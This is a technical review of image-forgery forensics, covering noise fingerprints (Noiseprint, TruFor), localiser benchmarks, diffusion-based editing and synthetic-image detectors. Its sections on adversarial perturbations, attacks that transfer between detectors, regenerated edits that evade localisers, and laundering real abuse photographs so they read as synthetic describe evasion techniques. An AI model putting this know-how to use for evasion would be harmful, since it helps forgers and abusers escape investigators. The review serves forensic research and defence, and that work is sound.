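In 2004 Popescu and Farid proposed measuring the strength of the noise in each part of a picture, reasoning that a pasted region keeps the noise level of the picture it came from. Noise strength doesn't capture the pattern that a camera's processing also gives the noise. Later methods borrowed "rich models" from steganalysis. These apply many high-pass filters, which keep rapid changes between neighbouring pixels and discard slow ones, then count how often small combinations of the filtered values occur side by side.

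Splicebuster, a widely used program for detecting spliced images, filters an image with a third-order derivative. It multiplies four neighbouring pixels by −1, 3, −3 and 1 and adds the results. A smooth ramp of 10, 20, 30, 40 gives 0, so the filter removes it. The values 50, 52, 49, 51 from a noisy wall give 10. But the edge of a window, 51, 51, 120, 120, gives −138, so strong edges still hide the noise that the program analyses.

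The layers of a convolutional network slide small grids of weights over their input and add up the products, which is also how a high-pass filter works. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's errors. Without any restriction, a network tends to learn what pictures show, because scene content is much stronger than the traces. The first forensic networks therefore began with a layer of fixed high-pass filters. Belhassen Bayar and Matthew Stamm then let training choose the filters, but required the central weight to be −1 and the others to add up to 1. Each filter predicts a pixel from its neighbours and subtracts the true value, so a flat area gives zero whatever the other weights are. Berthet (2022) reviewed the field in *Deep Learning Methods and Advancements in Digital Image Forensics* and still concluded that networks need a first step that brings out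 traces hidden by content.

ManTra-Net was an early general-purpose network. According to *DocQT* (2026), it was trained to recognise 385 types of manipulation and marks places whose features differ from their surroundings. Many other networks worked well only on pictures that resembled their training data. For example, one that compared patches by camera model did much worse on pictures from cameras that were not in its training data.

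### Noiseprint's matching rule

Cozzolino and Verdoliva (2018), in *Noiseprint*, trained a network to turn any picture into a residual, called a noiseprint, that keeps the processing traces of the camera model and removes the scene. They started from a neural denoiser that outputs the noise in a picture instead of a clean version. Such a denoiser is easy to train because researchers can add artificial noise to a clean patch and use that noise as the target output. No such target exists for a noiseprint, so they trained the network on comparisons between patches.

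Two patches count as matching only if they come from the same camera model and the same position in the frame. Patches cut at different offsets usually have misaligned JPEG grids and colour mosaics, so treating them as matches would teach the network to average these patterns away.

Each training step took 200 patches of 48 by 48 pixels, in 50 groups of four matching patches. Comparing every patch with every other gives 19,900 pairs, 300 of them matching. Let $d_{ij}$ be the squared distance between the network's outputs for patches $i$ and $j$. The network's outputs define a share for each possible partner of patch $i$,

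$$p_i(j) = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-d_{ik}}},$$

and the loss for patch $i$ is

$$L_i = -\log \sum_{j \text{ matches } i} p_i(j).$$

If a patch has one match at distance 1 and two non-matches at distance 3, the match gets a share of $0.368/(0.368 + 2 \times 0.050) = 0.79$ and the loss is 0.24. If all three were equally far away, the share would be a third and the loss 1.10. Training therefore pulls matching outputs together and pushes the others apart. Scene content doesn't help the network lower the loss, because the patches in a group come from different photographs, and neither do traces common to all cameras.

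A second term rewards outputs whose average power spectrum is flat, meaning that power is spread evenly across frequencies. The measure of flatness is the ratio of the spectrum's geometric mean to its arithmetic mean. The term encourages different camera models to have their peaks at different frequencies, which makes them easier to tell apart.

The result identifies a camera model rather than an individual device because the matching rule counts two units of the same model as a match. Each sensor has its own PRNU, so the rule favours the traces that the units share, which come from demosaicing, sharpening and compression. The network also applies the same weights everywhere in the frame, so it can learn to strengthen a regular grid but cannot store the random sensitivity of each pixel of each camera.

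Cozzolino and Verdoliva used 125 cameras of 70 models, 100 for training and 25 for validation, and trained a separate network for each JPEG quality. The network's output is a map the size of the photograph, with a fine regular texture and faint remains of the scene. A pasted object often appears as a patch where the texture is missing or misaligned. To mark such patches automatically, Cozzolino and Verdoliva reused Splicebuster's procedure, which describes the texture around each point and sorts the points into two groups with the expectation-maximisation algorithm. Once the network is trained, the method needs only the photograph being checked, with no reference camera or examples of forgeries. It can miss an object pasted from a photograph taken with the same camera model if the object's texture happens to line up with the texture around it.

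Cozzolino and Verdoliva compared 15 methods on nine datasets using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect map and about 0 for a random one. Noiseprint averaged 0.403. Splicebuster, which differs only in using the plain filter's residual, averaged 0.365, and error level analysis came thirteenth with 0.122. Their *Camera-based Image Forgery Localization using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) also reports that Noiseprint localised forgeries better than a PRNU-based method, because scene content disturbs Noiseprint less.

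Noiseprint reached an F1 of 0.78 on DSO-1, a set of large splices in uncompressed files, but only 0.35 on raw photographs from four cameras, where a much simpler demosaicing test reached 0.45. These scores use the best threshold for each picture, which only someone who already knows which region was forged can choose.

### TruFor's three outputs

Noiseprint works poorly on resized or recompressed pictures. To address this, Guillaro, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022), in *TruFor*, added a third condition to the matching rule. In their new fingerprint, Noiseprint++, two patches match only if they share camera model, position and editing history. The researchers trained it on 24,757 untouched photographs from 1,475 camera models, which they put through random combinations of resizing, compression and changes of brightness or contrast, 512 in all. Noiseprint++ can therefore also detect a region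 that was processed differently after leaving the camera, such as a face that a forger enlarged before pasting it.

TruFor feeds the Noiseprint++ map and the ordinary colour image into two parallel branches of a network originally designed to outline objects. The branches exchange information at each of four stages, so reliable features in one can suppress noisy features in the other. TruFor then uses the combined features to produce a localisation map, a confidence map and a score for the whole image.

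The localisation map gives each pixel an anomaly value $a$ between 0 and 1. Guillaro and colleagues trained this part on forged pictures with known masks. They then trained the confidence map to predict how far the anomaly value can be trusted. Its target is

$$t = (1-g)(1-a) + g\,a,$$

where $g$ is 1 for an altered pixel and 0 for an untouched one. An altered pixel with an anomaly value of 0.9 has a target of 0.9. An untouched pixel with the same anomaly value is a false alarm and has a target of 0.1.

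TruFor computes the minimum, maximum, average and mean square of the anomaly map, giving more weight to pixels with high confidence. A small classifier turns these four numbers, and four more from the confidence map, into the image-level score. Suppose three quarters of a picture have an anomaly value of 0.1 with confidence 0.9, and the last quarter, a patch of odd texture, has a value of 0.9 with confidence 0.1. The plain average is 0.30 and the weighted average is 0.13, so the patch has little effect on the score.

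Guillaro and colleagues compared two ways of scoring 1,000 edited web pictures and their untouched counterparts. When they used the highest value in the anomaly map as the score, the AUC was 0.974, but accuracy at the usual threshold was 50.5%, no better than guessing. Using the confidence map and the classifier raised accuracy to 90.5%.

The same pictures show what the two inputs contribute. These are F1 scores at the best threshold for each picture.

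| Input to the network | Original | Resized | Resized and recompressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noiseprint++ only | 0.974 | 0.925 | 0.649 |
| Colour image only | 0.917 | 0.780 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.765 |

On original files, TruFor's performance comes mostly from the Noiseprint++ fingerprint. After recompression, the colour image alone gives nearly all of the performance, so a TruFor map of a much-shared picture depends largely on cues such as edges and odd-looking objects. Software that redraws every pixel completely removes the contrast that Noiseprint++ relies on. Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos (2026) trained a replacement fingerprint for that case in *DiffusionPrint*.

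CAT-Net specialises in compression, with one branch for the colour image and one for the JPEG frequency coefficients. According to *Learning JPEG Compression Artifacts for Image Manipulation Detection and Localization*, its developers first trained the coefficient branch to distinguish single compression from double compression, which leaves gaps in the histogram. Training on forgeries progressed faster after this. In 16 of 24 settings with recompressed test pictures, CAT-Net had the highest F1 of the networks they compared.

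### Familiar and unfamiliar pictures

CASIAv1, a common test set of splices and copy-moves, is closely related to CASIAv2, on which TruFor and CAT-Net were both trained. A high score from either network on CASIAv1 is therefore mostly evidence that it performs well on images similar to its training data. The table gives the F1 scores that Guillaro and colleagues measured with the threshold fixed at 0.5.

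| Test set | Contents | Noiseprint | CAT-Net v2 | TruFor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIAv1+ | splicing, copy-move (familiar) | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Columbia | splicing | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| DSO-1 | splicing | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| VIPP | made for double-JPEG tests | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Coverage | copy-move | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| NIST16 | splicing, copy-move, inpainting | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
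| OpenForensics | generated faces | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| CocoGlide | generated objects | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

New datasets are not always hard for a detector. TruFor scored higher on Columbia and DSO-1, which contain large splices with little later processing, than on CASIAv1+. Coverage, which contains objects copied next to similar ones, and NIST16, which mixes several kinds of manipulation, are more worrying.

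Liang and Sheng (2026), in *Bridging the Micro-Macro Gap*, trained the networks in one framework and compared them. TruFor scored 0.82 on CASIAv1 and 0.34 on NIST16, and CAT-Net scored 0.81 and 0.25. Their own network, which adds a model pretrained on images and captions, scored 0.88 and 0.41. Newer designs have raised both scores, but a large gap between them remains. The gap is wider for generative edits. After training on edits from one generator, TruFor scored 0.76 on that generator's edits and 0.12 on edits from the newer Flux.1.

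Training affects a detector's performance so much that scores for the same detector can differ widely. CAT-Net scored 0.81 on CASIAv1 in Liang and Sheng's comparison but 0.28 in *Learning and Comparing Local Traces for Weakly Supervised Image Manipulation Localization* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026).

A method with good localisation scores can also raise many false alarms. *ForensicsSAM* (Peng, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested image-level verdicts on ten datasets. A localiser called CoDE correctly flagged all 201 pictures in a set that contained only forgeries. On DSO-1, where half the pictures are untouched, its accuracy was exactly 50%, the same as a detector that flags everything. TruFor had the highest average accuracy among the existing methods, 76%.

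### Blur, noise and recompression

Sharing a picture online degrades it, which lowers some networks' performance more than others'. Guillaro and colleagues tested several networks on copies of three datasets that had passed through Facebook and WhatsApp. On DSO-1, TruFor's F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.69 after Facebook and 0.47 after WhatsApp, while CAT-Net's fell from 0.58 to 0.31 and 0.25. On CASIAv1, TruFor's F1 stayed above 0.71 on both platforms, probably because the pictures in that dataset are small enough that they weren't shrunk much.

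*Revisiting Image Manipulation Localization under Realistic Manipulation Scenarios* (2025) tests each kind of damage at six increasing strengths. These are the F1 scores for undamaged pictures and for each kind of damage at its strongest setting.

| | Undamaged | Noise | Blur | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruFor | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| CAT-Net | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

CAT-Net's advantage under JPEG fits its design. Light recompression even raised its score slightly, to 0.55. TruFor lost the most to blur, which removes the fine detail that Noiseprint++ reads.

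Wang and colleagues trained their network only on labels that record whether each picture is authentic or manipulated, because drawing exact masks for thousands of forgeries is expensive. The network reached a pixel F1 of 0.46 on CASIAv1 and between 0.28 and 0.60 on four datasets it had not seen. On CASIAv1, JPEG compression at quality 40 reduced the score to 0.20, strong noise to 0.19 and strong blur to 0.18. No other method in their robustness comparison did better at any of these settings.

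Berthet found that neural image compression, which stores a learned code for a picture and regenerates fine detail from it, hurt forgery detection more than other processing that degraded the image equally. People may save photographs in such a format without intending to hide anything.

### Why aimed changes work when random ones do not

Neural networks are differentiable, so software can calculate how a slight change to any weight or input pixel would affect the output. Training uses this calculation to adjust the weights in the direction that reduces the error. Someone who has the network can instead hold the weights fixed and change each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error. This change to the image is called an adversarial perturbation.

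A simple model shows why tiny changes to pixels can fool a detector. Suppose a detector multiplies each of the 262,144 pixels in a 512 by 512 picture by a weight of 0.0001 or −0.0001 and adds up the results. Random changes of one grey level largely cancel and move the total by about 0.05. If every change has the same sign as its pixel's weight, the total moves by 26, about 500 times as much. Real networks are not this simple, but the example explains how a detector can be robust to random noise and still not secure. The forger also doesn't need to understand the trace that the network detects. Stamm had to design a method against each kind of histogram test, whereas one general procedure works against any network whose weights the forger has.

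Forensic networks are attractive targets for forgers because they rely on very faint signals. Barni and colleagues gave another reason in 2018. The possible inputs to a network vastly outnumber its training images, so a forger can look for inputs unlike anything it was trained on. They also distinguished forgers with perfect knowledge of the detector from those with limited knowledge, who attack a substitute and hope the same attack works on the real detector.

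*Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (2020), by Nicholas Carlini and Hany Farid, describes an early attack on a synthetic image detector, a classifier that judges whether a whole image came from a generative model. The detector had an AUC of 0.95. With full access to it, Carlini and Farid reduced the AUC to 0.0005 by changing pixel values by at most one level, so that almost every generated image scored as more genuine than the real photographs. Without access, they still reduced the AUC to 0.22. *The Tug-of-War Between Deepfake Generation and Detection* (2024) cites later papers that extended such attacks to other detectors.

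Localisers have the same weakness. In *Active Adversarial Noise Suppression for Image Forgery Localization*, Peng, Tan and colleagues (2025) attacked four of them with full access to the models. They used six standard algorithms, five of which changed pixels by at most three grey levels. One localiser, CoDE, kept 24% of its original F1 against the simplest attack and between 3% and 9% against the other five. The F1 of another, IF-OSN, fell from 0.71 to 0.04 on the Columbia set under the strongest attack. IF-OSN had been trained to withstand the damage social networks do to images, but this did not protect it. The study did not include TruFor or CAT-Net.

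### Recompression and unseen detectors

Peng and colleagues tried to counter such faint perturbations by applying JPEG compression, resizing, added noise and median filtering before localisation. None helped noticeably against the simplest attack. Against another, which looks for the smallest change that empties the localisation map, they recovered part of the performance, but the localisers still scored well below their results on unattacked pictures.

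Processing an image to remove the perturbation works better for networks that recognise objects, since a cat is still recognisable after strong compression. In forensics, the perturbation and the evidence are both faint, fine detail, so processing strong enough to remove the perturbation is likely to damage the evidence too.

Most forgers will not have the network that an analyst uses, but many recent localisers are adapted from large public models, which forgers can use to attack them. Peng, Tan and colleagues demonstrated this in *ForensicsSAM*. They computed perturbations using only the image encoder of the Segment Anything Model, a public model for outlining objects, and tested them on three localisers built on that model, without using the localisers' own weights or training data. The perturbations were larger than in the full-access study, at up to 8 or 12 grey levels.

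| Localiser | F1 before attack | F1 after attack, range over eight settings |
|---|---|---|
| AutoSAM | 0.63 | 0.24–0.26 |
| FakeShield | 0.59 | 0.26–0.28 |
| SAFIRE | 0.57 | 0.32–0.39 |

An F1 score near 0.25 may mean complete failure. The tests score both a map and its inverse and keep the better result, so an empty map gets the same score as one that marks the whole picture. If the altered region covers 14% of the picture, that score is $2 \times 0.14/1.14 = 0.25$.

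Attacks transfer unevenly between unrelated detectors. *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (2026) presents Tricker, an attack network trained once against one synthetic image detector and then tested on others. When it was trained on either D³ or RINE and tested on the other, the other detector still caught 17% of the attacked images in one direction and 48% in the reverse. Of two older perturbation methods in the same comparison, the one that transferred better also did more visible damage to the images. A forger without the analyst's detector therefore has a fair chance of success but cannot be sure.

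### Defences and their costs

The most direct defence is adversarial training, which adds attacked pictures to the training data. Its main weakness, as Barni and colleagues pointed out, is that the retrained detector resists attacks made on the old version, but a forger can still attack the new one. In their review of defences, Peng and colleagues add that adversarial training takes a lot of computation, often fails against other kinds of attack, and can lower performance on unattacked pictures.

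*ForensicsSAM* is designed to avoid that last cost. A small classifier first checks each picture for an adversarial perturbation, and the system switches on extra layers only when the classifier detects one. These layers, trained to restore the features of the unattacked picture, raised F1 on attacked pictures from 0.25 to 0.66 and left F1 on clean ones at 0.75. Across all attacks the system kept 84–87% of its clean performance, although on Coverage its score fell from 0.78 to about 0.5.

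The classifier was 99.8% accurate on clean pictures and at least as accurate on attacked ones. But the test perturbations were all at least as strong as the strongest ones it was trained on, and weaker ones should be harder to spot. The attacks on localisation also came from the public encoder, so the results do not cover a forger who has the complete defended system.

The same group's other 2025 paper left the localiser unchanged and put a small network in front of it to add a counter-perturbation to every incoming picture. The researchers trained this network on one attack and tested it on six. Under attack, CoDE kept 3–24% of its F1 without the network and 95–100% with it. On forged pictures without an adversarial perturbation, the four localisers kept 94–99% of their scores when the network was added. Pixel F1 does not measure how the network affects false alarms on untouched photographs.

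Here too the forger knew the localiser but not the defence. Someone who had both could calculate how each pixel affects the output of the two networks together. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to thirteen published defences for ordinary image classifiers and got past all of them. The recovery to 95% or more therefore measures how well the defence works against a forger who does not expect it.

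An ensemble combines several detectors, which helps because attacks carry over unevenly from one detector to another. RINE still catches 17% of images altered to fool only D³, and D³ still catches 48% of those altered to fool only RINE. An analyst who acts on an alarm from either detector keeps these detections but also gets more false alarms, since two detectors that each flag 5% of innocent images may together flag almost 10%. A forger who knows which detectors are in the ensemble can also target all of them at once.

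Barni and colleagues mention that a detector can be made harder to fool by choosing the features it examines at random, according to a secret key. This worked for an older type of classifier, even against forgers who knew everything about it except the key. The protection lasts only while the key stays secret, and an expert witness may have to disclose how a detector reached its result.

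## Editing tools that redraw the whole image

The localisers in the previous section mark a region because its traces differ from those around it. Many AI editing tools remove that difference by redrawing the whole image. If a user selects a dog on a lawn and asks for a cat, the tool may also redraw the lawn. The lawn looks almost the same, but its pixel values now come from a neural network instead of a camera.

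### Why every pixel changes

Most current image generators use latent diffusion, which means they work on a compressed version of the picture. An autoencoder has two networks: an encoder turns pixels into a compact code, and a decoder turns the code back into pixels. Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open generators, stores four numbers for each block of eight by eight pixels, so a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with 786,432 colour values, becomes a code of 16,384 numbers. To make a picture, the generator fills a code with random noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by a text prompt.

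For inpainting, the program encodes the photograph $x$, puts noise into the selected region $M$ of the code, removes that noise and decodes the result:

$$\tilde{x} = D\big(\mathrm{denoise}(E(x), M)\big).$$

Here $E$ is the encoder and $D$ the decoder. Even if the program leaves the code outside the selected region untouched, the decoder computes the whole picture from the code, without access to the original pixels. The background therefore also goes through the autoencoder, from pixels to code and back.

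*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) explains why this round trip removes sensor noise. The paper treats a photograph as a scene $s$ plus noise $n$, and assumes that the code $z$ stores the scene but almost none of the noise. Training minimizes the decoder's squared error. Suppose three photographs of the same wall lead to the same code, and noise makes one pixel read 98 in the first, 100 in the second and 102 in the third. The decoder can output only one value for that pixel. The total squared error is 8 if it outputs 100 and 20 if it outputs 98. The best output is always the average of the pictures that share the code, and the noise cancels out in the average.

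The law of total variance expresses the loss:

$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[x \mid z]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(x \mid z)\big].$$

The decoded picture keeps the first term, which is the variation that the code can explain, and loses the second, which is the variation among pictures with the same code. Noise makes up most of the finest detail, so the loss is greatest there. If the scene contributes a variance of 4 to the finest detail and the noise contributes 9, the decoded picture keeps 4 of the 13. PRNU disappears along with the random noise. Although it is constant for one camera, the autoencoder was trained on pictures from a great many cameras, and its code is too small to store each one's pattern.

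The argument depends on the code ignoring noise, which Nebioglu and colleagues present as an empirical observation, not a certainty. Developers also train autoencoders to produce sharp, realistic pictures, so a decoder can add fine detail of its own. In tests on real photographs, however, the round trip did the most damage to pictures with a lot of fine detail (a correlation of 0.94). It also destroyed the PRNU match. Nebioglu and colleagues then measured how inpainting changed the frequency spectrum of the unedited background. The round trip alone reproduced 97% of the change, and the denoising steps added less than 2%.

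Some generators have better autoencoders. The one in FLUX.1, a newer family of open models, stores 16 numbers per block instead of four and changes the background less. RePaint, an older method that works directly on pixels, leaves the background unchanged but takes about nine minutes for a 256-by-256-pixel image.

### Which tools keep the original pixels

After generating the new content, a tool can copy it back into the original photograph, producing a spliced edit in which every pixel outside the selected region keeps its old value. If the tool instead returns the decoder's output as it is, the result is a fully regenerated edit. Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2024) built *TGIF*, a collection of about 75,000 edited pictures, to compare the two.

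Adobe Photoshop's Generative Fill, which uses the Firefly model, splices its edits into the original image and blends the border over a few pixels. Automatic1111, a popular interface for Stable Diffusion, also has a mode that keeps the original background. Researchers disagree about whether diffusers, a widely used software library from Hugging Face, splices its edits. *TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026), the extended version of the collection, lists it among the tools that do. Nebioglu and colleagues ran it and found that it splices only as an option. They are probably right about the version they used, because its default output was as easy to recognise as other regenerated pictures.

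Splicing is not always practical or necessary. SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model, slightly discolours the entire picture, so a patch of its output stands out when pasted into the original. Newer models also accept larger pictures. A tool that can handle the whole photograph does not need to splice its result back in to preserve the full resolution, as a tool limited to 512 by 512 pixels does.

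Instruction-based editors, which have spread since 2025, let the user upload a picture and type a request such as "make the jacket red" without selecting a region. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing*, a 2026 comparison of such editors, includes GPT-Image-2.5 Flare, Nano Banana 2 Lite, FLUX.2 Max, Seedream 5.0 and Qwen-Image-2.1. Without a selected region, the software has no outline to follow when restoring the original pixels, unless it works one out itself. *ManipShield* (2025) describes three earlier editors of this type, FLUX Kontext, Nano Banana and Seedream 4, as making global edits.

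That description does not measure which pixels change. Nebioglu and colleagues could not test closed editors that redraw the whole picture, because these editors provide no mask. They call this the main gap in their work. TGIF2 leaves instruction-based editors to future research. The figures below therefore come from open models and Photoshop, and the most popular current editors may behave differently.

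### Localisers on spliced and regenerated edits

For the original TGIF, Mareen and colleagues took 3,124 photographs and used three tools to replace an object in each with a generated object of the same kind, such as a real cat with an artificial one. They saved the Stable Diffusion 2 edits in both forms, so the generated object is the same in each pair and only the treatment of the background differs. These are the F1 scores of the three best localisers on those edits. MMFusion, like TruFor, combines the colour image with several forensic traces.

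| Localiser | Regenerated | Spliced | Spliced, then JPEG quality 80 | Spliced, then WebP quality 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-Net | 0.04 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| TruFor | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| MMFusion | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The localisers found the spliced cats but missed the regenerated ones, although the cats were identical. A single JPEG save hurt their performance nearly as much as regeneration did. CAT-Net's collapse is surprising, because it handled recompression well in the tests in the previous section. This may be because the photographs, which came from Flickr, started at a higher quality than 80. The new save would then have hidden the finer rounding left by the old one, which is the trace CAT-Net uses.

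TGIF2, published in March 2026, contains 271,788 edited pictures. It extends the original TGIF dataset with edits made by three versions of FLUX.1 (schnell, dev and Fill). It also adds edits in random rectangles, which may cover part of a wall or half of a sign instead of a whole object.

| Localiser | Spliced, objects | Spliced, random areas | Regenerated, objects | Regenerated, random areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
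| CAT-Net | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| TruFor | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| MMFusion | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| IF-OSN | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

TruFor's score of 0.22 on regenerated objects may have little to do with forensic traces. The score falls to 0.08 when the edited area is a random rectangle, which suggests that TruFor often marked objects simply because they were objects. CAT-Net does not favor objects, because it relies on compression traces, which work equally well on an object or a patch of wall.

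Regeneration changes the background by an amount that looks small but is large compared with the traces. From Mareen and colleagues' figures, the typical difference works out at about 6 grey levels for FLUX.1 schnell and dev, 11 for Stable Diffusion 2 and 32 for the discoloured SDXL pictures. The PRNU of the Canon camera in the earlier example shifts a pixel by 0.7 of a level.

### What synthetic image detectors can and cannot see

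Synthetic image detectors have the opposite weakness. In 2024, Mareen and colleagues tested them on spliced edits and found that none could detect the generated region. Nebioglu and colleagues found the same weakness with Photoshop. A well-known detector was 95% accurate on regenerated pictures but 58% accurate on Photoshop's output, where guessing would give 50%.

On regenerated edits, several of these detectors do well. The table gives their AUC in TGIF2, for edited objects.

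| Detector | Stable Diffusion 2 | SDXL | FLUX.1 schnell | FLUX.1 dev | FLUX.1 Fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCraft | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| B-Free | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| SPAI | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| RINE, trained on latent diffusion images | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| CNNDetect | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.62 |

B-Free and RINE are much weaker on FLUX.1, probably in part because its autoencoder preserves more detail. Across four inpainting methods, Nebioglu and colleagues found that one detector's accuracy tracked almost exactly how much the method disturbed the background, falling from 95% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 88% for FLUX.1 Fill and 55% for RePaint as the disturbance shrank. Four methods are a small sample, but the pattern fits the variance argument, in which a decoder that loses less detail leaves a weaker trace.

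PatchCraft has the best scores on FLUX.1, but only on files that have not been recompressed. In the 2024 test, its AUC on Stable Diffusion 2 edits fell from 0.98 to 0.66 after a JPEG save at quality 80. DIMD, a detector trained on latent diffusion images, stayed at 1.00 after the same save. But its AUC on SDXL edits dropped from 0.94 to 0.61 after strong compression in WebP, a format common on websites.

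None of these detectors shows where the edit is. When a tool regenerates the whole image, they flag a holiday picture with a lamp post removed in much the same way as an entirely invented scene. A newspaper editor would need to know which kind of image they had.

### Training localisers on regenerated edits

Mareen and colleagues retrained two localisers, TruFor and MMFusion, on regenerated pictures, counting only the selected region as altered. Training on all the generators, with both object edits and random rectangles, raised average F1 on regenerated edits from 0.13 to 0.74 for MMFusion and from 0.14 to about 0.75 for TruFor. A regenerated picture therefore still contains evidence of where the edit is, although the original networks could not use it.

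Networks trained only on edited objects learned to mark prominent objects, whether or not they had been edited. After such training, MMFusion scored 0.80 on objects edited with FLUX.1 schnell but 0.58 on random rectangles edited with the same model. In one test picture, Stable Diffusion 2 had redrawn a rectangle in the background and visibly changed a sign. A version of TruFor trained on objects missed the sign and marked an unedited tennis racket. Its training pictures contained no edited rackets, so it had not simply learned to mark rackets. Adding random rectangles to the training pictures raised MMFusion's scores on FLUX.1 schnell to 0.86 for objects and 0.94 for rectangles.

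The larger problem is that the networks overfit to the generators in their training data. When trained only on FLUX.1 objects, MMFusion scored 0.89 on objects edited with FLUX.1 schnell, 0.20 with SDXL and 0.10 with Stable Diffusion 2. An analyst seldom knows which generator a forger used, and new ones appear every few months.

Even localisers for spliced edits can lose their generality in this way. TruFor scored 0.12 on FLUX.1 after Liang and Sheng trained it on edits from another generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their own network fell from 0.81 to 0.24. According to Mareen and colleagues, the collection behind these tests contains no regenerated edits. Yet the original TruFor, trained on older kinds of forgery, scored between 0.73 and 0.79 on the spliced FLUX.1 objects in TGIF2. The comparison is rough because the collections differ, but it suggests that training on one generator can teach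 a network to rely on that generator's patterns instead of the mismatch between a pasted region and its surroundings, which does not depend on the generator.

Mareen and colleagues found that better-looking edits tended to be easier to localise. F1 scores had a weak to moderate positive correlation with automatic ratings of visual quality, between 0.28 and 0.42. They could not explain why the retrained networks did so much better on FLUX.1 than on Stable Diffusion 2, where TruFor reached only 0.49 on objects.

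### DiffusionPrint

Retraining TruFor does not change its fingerprint extractor, Noiseprint++, which relies on camera and editing traces that regeneration largely erases. DiffusionPrint, which Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos published in April 2026, replaces Noiseprint++ with a network trained to distinguish newly generated content from real content that has only been through a decoder.

Like Noiseprint, the network learns from matching and non-matching patches, here 64 by 64 pixels in size. Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos make matching patches in two ways:

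- They take a patch of a real photograph and the same patch after inpainting somewhere else in the picture. The scene is the same in both, but one patch has made the round trip, so the network learns to ignore the round trip's effects.
- They take a patch of a fully generated picture and have the same model redraw it. Both versions come from one generator, so the network learns the pattern that this generator leaves.

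Each non-matching pair combines a real patch with a generated one. For each patch, training uses the 512 most similar patches of the opposite kind in memory, because the network would learn little from obviously different ones. Training the network to also identify each patch's generator raised its accuracy at distinguishing real and generated patches from 86% to 88%.

Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos inserted DiffusionPrint into TruFor and trained the combination on TGIF2's regenerated objects. These are the F1 scores with each fingerprint.

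| Generator | Objects, Noiseprint++ | Objects, DiffusionPrint | Random areas, Noiseprint++ | Random areas, DiffusionPrint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| SDXL | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| FLUX.1 schnell | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| FLUX.1 dev | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.74 |

The largest gain is 28 points, on random areas redrawn by FLUX.1 dev. The new fingerprint hardly helps on Stable Diffusion 2. The combined network still sometimes marks prominent unedited objects as edited.

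More varied training pictures helped MMFusion more than the new fingerprint, DiffusionPrint. With Noiseprint++ and training on objects, MMFusion scored 0.50 on random areas redrawn by FLUX.1 dev. Switching to DiffusionPrint raised the score to 0.73, while keeping Noiseprint++ and adding random rectangles to the training raised it to 0.87. Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos did not test the two changes together.

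Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos tested a version of DiffusionPrint trained without any FLUX.1 images. With it, TruFor scored 0.68 on random areas redrawn by FLUX.1 dev, still well above 0.46. But they trained the rest of the localiser on FLUX.1 edits, so the result shows that the fingerprint carries over to a new generator, not that a finished localiser would. Because an analyst can't tell beforehand whether an edit is spliced or regenerated, they suggest a future system that uses both camera and generator traces.

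### Making a real photograph look synthetic

Regenerating a photograph causes the same loss even if nothing is edited. Forensic researchers call this image laundering. In *When Synthetic Traces Hide Real Content*, Mandelli, Bestagini and Tubaro (2024) describe how a person who has photographed the abuse of a child could pass the pictures through a generator's autoencoder, and investigators who rely on a synthetic image detector might conclude that no real child was involved.

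Mandelli and colleagues laundered about 1,000 real portraits by passing them through the autoencoders of four Stable Diffusion versions. The copies looked almost identical to the originals, but a detector they had trained on real and generated faces, without laundered ones, scored the great majority as synthetic. Laundering also severely weakened programs that identify the camera model, so it hides a picture's origin as well as its authenticity.

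The frequency spectrum of a laundered photograph still differs from that of a fully generated picture. Like a real photograph's, it has most of its energy at low frequencies, but it also has isolated peaks from the resizing steps inside the autoencoder. Generated pictures mostly have a more spread-out spectrum. Mandelli and colleagues therefore trained two detectors, the first to separate real pictures from those that have been through a generator, and the second to separate laundered pictures from fully generated ones. The system withstood compression and resizing. However, the laundered test pictures came from the same four Stable Diffusion versions as the training pictures, so the test gives little evidence about other generators.

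Some detectors are easier to mislead than others. Nebioglu and colleagues passed real photographs through an autoencoder and found that one detector flagged 91% of them, compared with 1% of the untouched originals. Other detectors flagged between 61% and 94%. In *Déjà VAE*, Pandey (2026) found that classifiers that read the final layer of a general-purpose vision network flagged only 15–25%. That layer mainly represents what a picture shows, which the autoencoder hardly changes. Classifiers that Pandey trained on autoencoded copies to read the middle layers flagged 98%.

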